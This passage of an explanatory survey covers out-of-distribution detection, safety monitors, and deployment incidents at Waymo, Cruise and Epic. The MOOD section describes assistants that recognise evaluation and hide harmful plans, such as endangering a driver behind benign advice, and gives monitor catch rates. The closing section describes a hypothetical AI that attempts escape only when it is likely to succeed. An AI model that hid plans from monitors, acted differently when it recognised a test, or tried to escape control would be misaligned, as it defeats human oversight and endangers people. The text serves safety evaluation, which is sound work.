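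These results look far better than those on MOOD, but the two benchmarks pose very different problems. T3's safe texts came mostly from collections of instructions for AI assistants, while many of the harmful ones came from social media. A detector could therefore score well partly by distinguishing instructions from social media posts, much as image detectors react to a dataset's style. In one of the paper's comparisons of safe and toxic text, even a plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944.

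T3 does worse when safe and harmful texts come from more similar sources. On OR-Bench, which supplied both the safe and the toxic prompts, it flagged 22–25% of safe prompts. On pairs of preferred and rejected responses from HH-RLHF, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, and no other method did significantly better. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic content in the "safe" responses. MOOD takes most of its prompts from HH-RLHF, although its responses are new.

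T3 also detects less obvious differences. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests reworded as innocent questions from a student. This is strong evidence for the method, unless the rewording gave these requests a shared, recognisable style.

T3 also uses the other texts under test, as SAL and PQ learning do. Without step 3, it flagged 21–35% of safe texts on four test sets, compared with under 2% for the full method. A benchmark contains many harmful texts from one source, which lie close together, so the ball around each is small and contains few safe texts. A lone harmful prompt among thousands of ordinary ones would have a larger ball and might look more typical.

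Finally, MOOD is a harder test. Its monitors must judge a whole conversation, where the only sign of trouble may be one false sentence about a failed tool call. They are allowed to flag at most 1% of familiar safe conversations. Running T3 on MOOD, with unsafe conversations as rare as they are in practice, would show how much of T3's advantage remains.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers choose the inputs for all these tests, which is a problem if a model can tell those inputs from real use. Feng and colleagues note that recent models increasingly mention in their written reasoning that someone may be evaluating them. Recognising a test is a form of OOD detection in which the model is the detector and the developers' prompts are the unusual inputs.

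As with image benchmarks, passing many tests is good evidence of reliability only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use. If a model behaves differently whenever an input looks like a test, even thousands of passes don't put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use. But a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and it may mention testing only because a scenario is implausible.

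In MOOD's scheming conversations, the assistant recognises that it may be under evaluation and changes its behaviour to hide a harmful plan. The monitor can read the plan in the assistant's written reasoning, yet the guard model caught only 37.1% of these conversations, and 51.4% with both detectors. In one, the assistant plans to put an angry driver in danger, then suggests pulling over and taking a short walk on the shoulder of the road. A monitor without access to the reasoning would see only that advice.

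## Whether warnings come in time in deployed systems

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes before the harm and a person or an automatic system can act on it. AUROC and FPR@95 measure neither condition. Records from driverless taxis and hospitals show several ways a system can recognise something and still fail to prevent harm.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there were already programmed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

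According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave its regulator, the first traffic signals failed at about noon and caused few problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

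*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

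The cars mostly recognised the dark signals, but remote staff could not answer their requests fast enough. Even a small shortfall is enough to cause long delays. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after an hour a new request waits six minutes. Formal models of asking for help assume a mentor who answers at once, but staff may be unable to do so when a power cut makes many cars ask at the same time.

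Waiting also does more harm when many cars do it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. It suggested that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent of the rest of the fleet.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert works as a shift detector for the whole fleet, using information that no single car has. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

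### A pedestrian beneath a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an engineering report that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds from the Cruise car's impact.

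| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane; braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision |
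| −0.25 | It sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software detected an obstacle in its lane and braked, even though it no longer recognised a pedestrian. But it then classified an unusual collision as a familiar type, a side impact, much as a cat-and-dog classifier must call a fox one or the other. Pulling over out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but here it added to the injuries. The car began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for remote staff to intervene.

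The wheel-slip response came too late to prevent the dragging but probably shortened it, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. To respond, the software only had to detect that the car wasn't moving as commanded, not that a person was under it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

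Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. That would have been much safer in this case, but it relies on the same kind of confirmation that caused queues at Waymo.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of its driving software. Cruise updated the collision detection system and says that a car with the update would have stayed still in the incident that prompted the recall. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur independently, a test fleet would have to drive about 30 to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

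### A sepsis model that needed outside checks

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018, the medical software company Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

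Outside researchers later compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

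Part of the discrepancy came from how sepsis was defined. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model had learned to predict a different label from the one clinicians needed, and a detector that checked whether patients' records looked familiar would not reveal this.

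Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also point to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and its limited ability to generalise. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may add little. The poor results therefore reflect more than distribution shift.

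Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital system had tuned on its own past patients. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. The last column gives the median time from a correct alert to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

| Hospital system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients with sepsis | Lead over clinicians |
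|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The second version beat the first at every site, but the site with the lowest AUROC had the longest lead time. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital couldn't safely copy another's. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so counting them as missed would reduce the share caught to about 42%.

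None of this was visible without checking outcomes. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, and recommend that every health system do this testing. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

### What regulators monitor

California regulates driverless taxis partly through their *operational design domain*, the places and conditions in which a company may operate them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain and publishes a description. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, requires the company to have a safety plan and to update it when changes affect the plan. In August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's updated plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*,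 2026).

Companies must also report stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. At the federal level, they report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as Cruise did the day after its collision, and file recalls for safety defects.

These rules cover where the cars may drive and what has already gone wrong, but they don't measure how unfamiliar a situation is. The power cut happened on streets where Waymo was allowed to operate. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and updated plans whenever a fleet or its service area grows. It also wants details of the stops, which it hasn't seen because Waymo claims they are confidential.

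Regulators can restrict where a system may operate after incidents. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

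### Changes that a detector of unfamiliar inputs can't register

Three things can change after deployment: the inputs, the correct answer for a given input, and what an action can cause. Let a(x) be the system's action on input x, y the correct answer, and c the cost of taking that action when y is correct. The expected cost is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x)}\big[c(a(x), y)\big]$$

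A detector with score s and threshold t raises an alarm with probability

$$\Pr_{x\sim p(x)}[s(x) < t]$$

The second formula depends only on p(x), the distribution of inputs. If the correct answers or the consequences of errors change while that distribution stays the same, the alarm rate doesn't change, however good the score is.

Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 invoices a day, gets 1% wrong, and has a detector that flags 5% of familiar invoices. At first, a person checks every payment, and correcting a mistake costs $1. Then either a new tax rule makes another 500 answers wrong, or the company lets the system send payments itself and each mistake costs $1,000.

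| Change | Errors per day | Cost per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $100 | 500 |
| New tax rule | 600 | $600 | 500 |
| System sends payments itself | 100 | $100,000 | 500 |

Real incidents often combine these changes. The dark traffic signals changed the inputs, and Waymo's cars detected that. But waiting at a junction also became more disruptive because so many other cars were waiting, and a single car might have had the same view on a quieter day. Epic's definition of sepsis differed from the clinicians', so the correct answers differed too. In the Cruise collision, the usual response became dangerous, but the camera and wheel data contained evidence of the reason, so better software could have detected it.

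Developers can sometimes make a hidden change visible by adding information about it to the system's input. Waymo's blackout marker does this for power cuts, and a payment system could receive a record of its own permissions. But somebody has to know about the change first. Otherwise, developers have to check outcomes to discover that the correct answers have changed. To discover a change in the harm an error can cause, they have to analyse what the system could do or wait for it to do harm.

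### The passage to irreversible harm

Waiting for harm is not an option if the harm is irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, argue among others that this makes one distribution shift uniquely dangerous: the passage of an AI system from being unable to being able to cause such harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test is safe only if a failure during the test can't cause irreversible harm, because the system is too weak or the developers have contained it.
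2. A system in use may later be capable enough to cause that harm.
3. Good behaviour in the first situation doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the second.
4. The first direct evidence about the second situation therefore comes when a failure can no longer be corrected.

Suppose one system never tries to escape human control, and another tries only when its chance of success is above 50%. If no safe test offers a chance above 10%, both systems pass every test, and more tests won't distinguish them. As with the impossibility theorems, the available data are the same in two cases that call for different decisions. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not help either, because a request can look ordinary on the day the system becomes able to do serious harm.

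The example assumes that the second system can judge its chances. Developers could use this by simulating a situation in which a harmful action appears likely to succeed. Such a test is safe and covers the relevant inputs, as long as the system doesn't recognise it as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among its methods and discusses awareness of evaluations and whether test results carry over to real use.

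The other main reply is that capability grows gradually and developers can measure it as it grows. A system can probably cause small, recoverable harms before it can cause irreversible ones, so its behaviour at each stage is evidence about the next. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI systems, is an example of such measurement. It reports that current agents can recreate complex programs without the source code, a task that would take people weeks. It also rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was.

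This reply is strongest if behaviour changes as gradually as capability. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

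METR's review of that report's section on misalignment gives only limited support to the gradual view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report, so it doesn't prove that the methods would fail. Still, a safety argument based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, which is when developers would need the methods to work.

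Measurement can also lag behind the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to leave time to respond, so crossing it unnoticed is not necessarily dangerous if enough time remains. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much time that leaves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.
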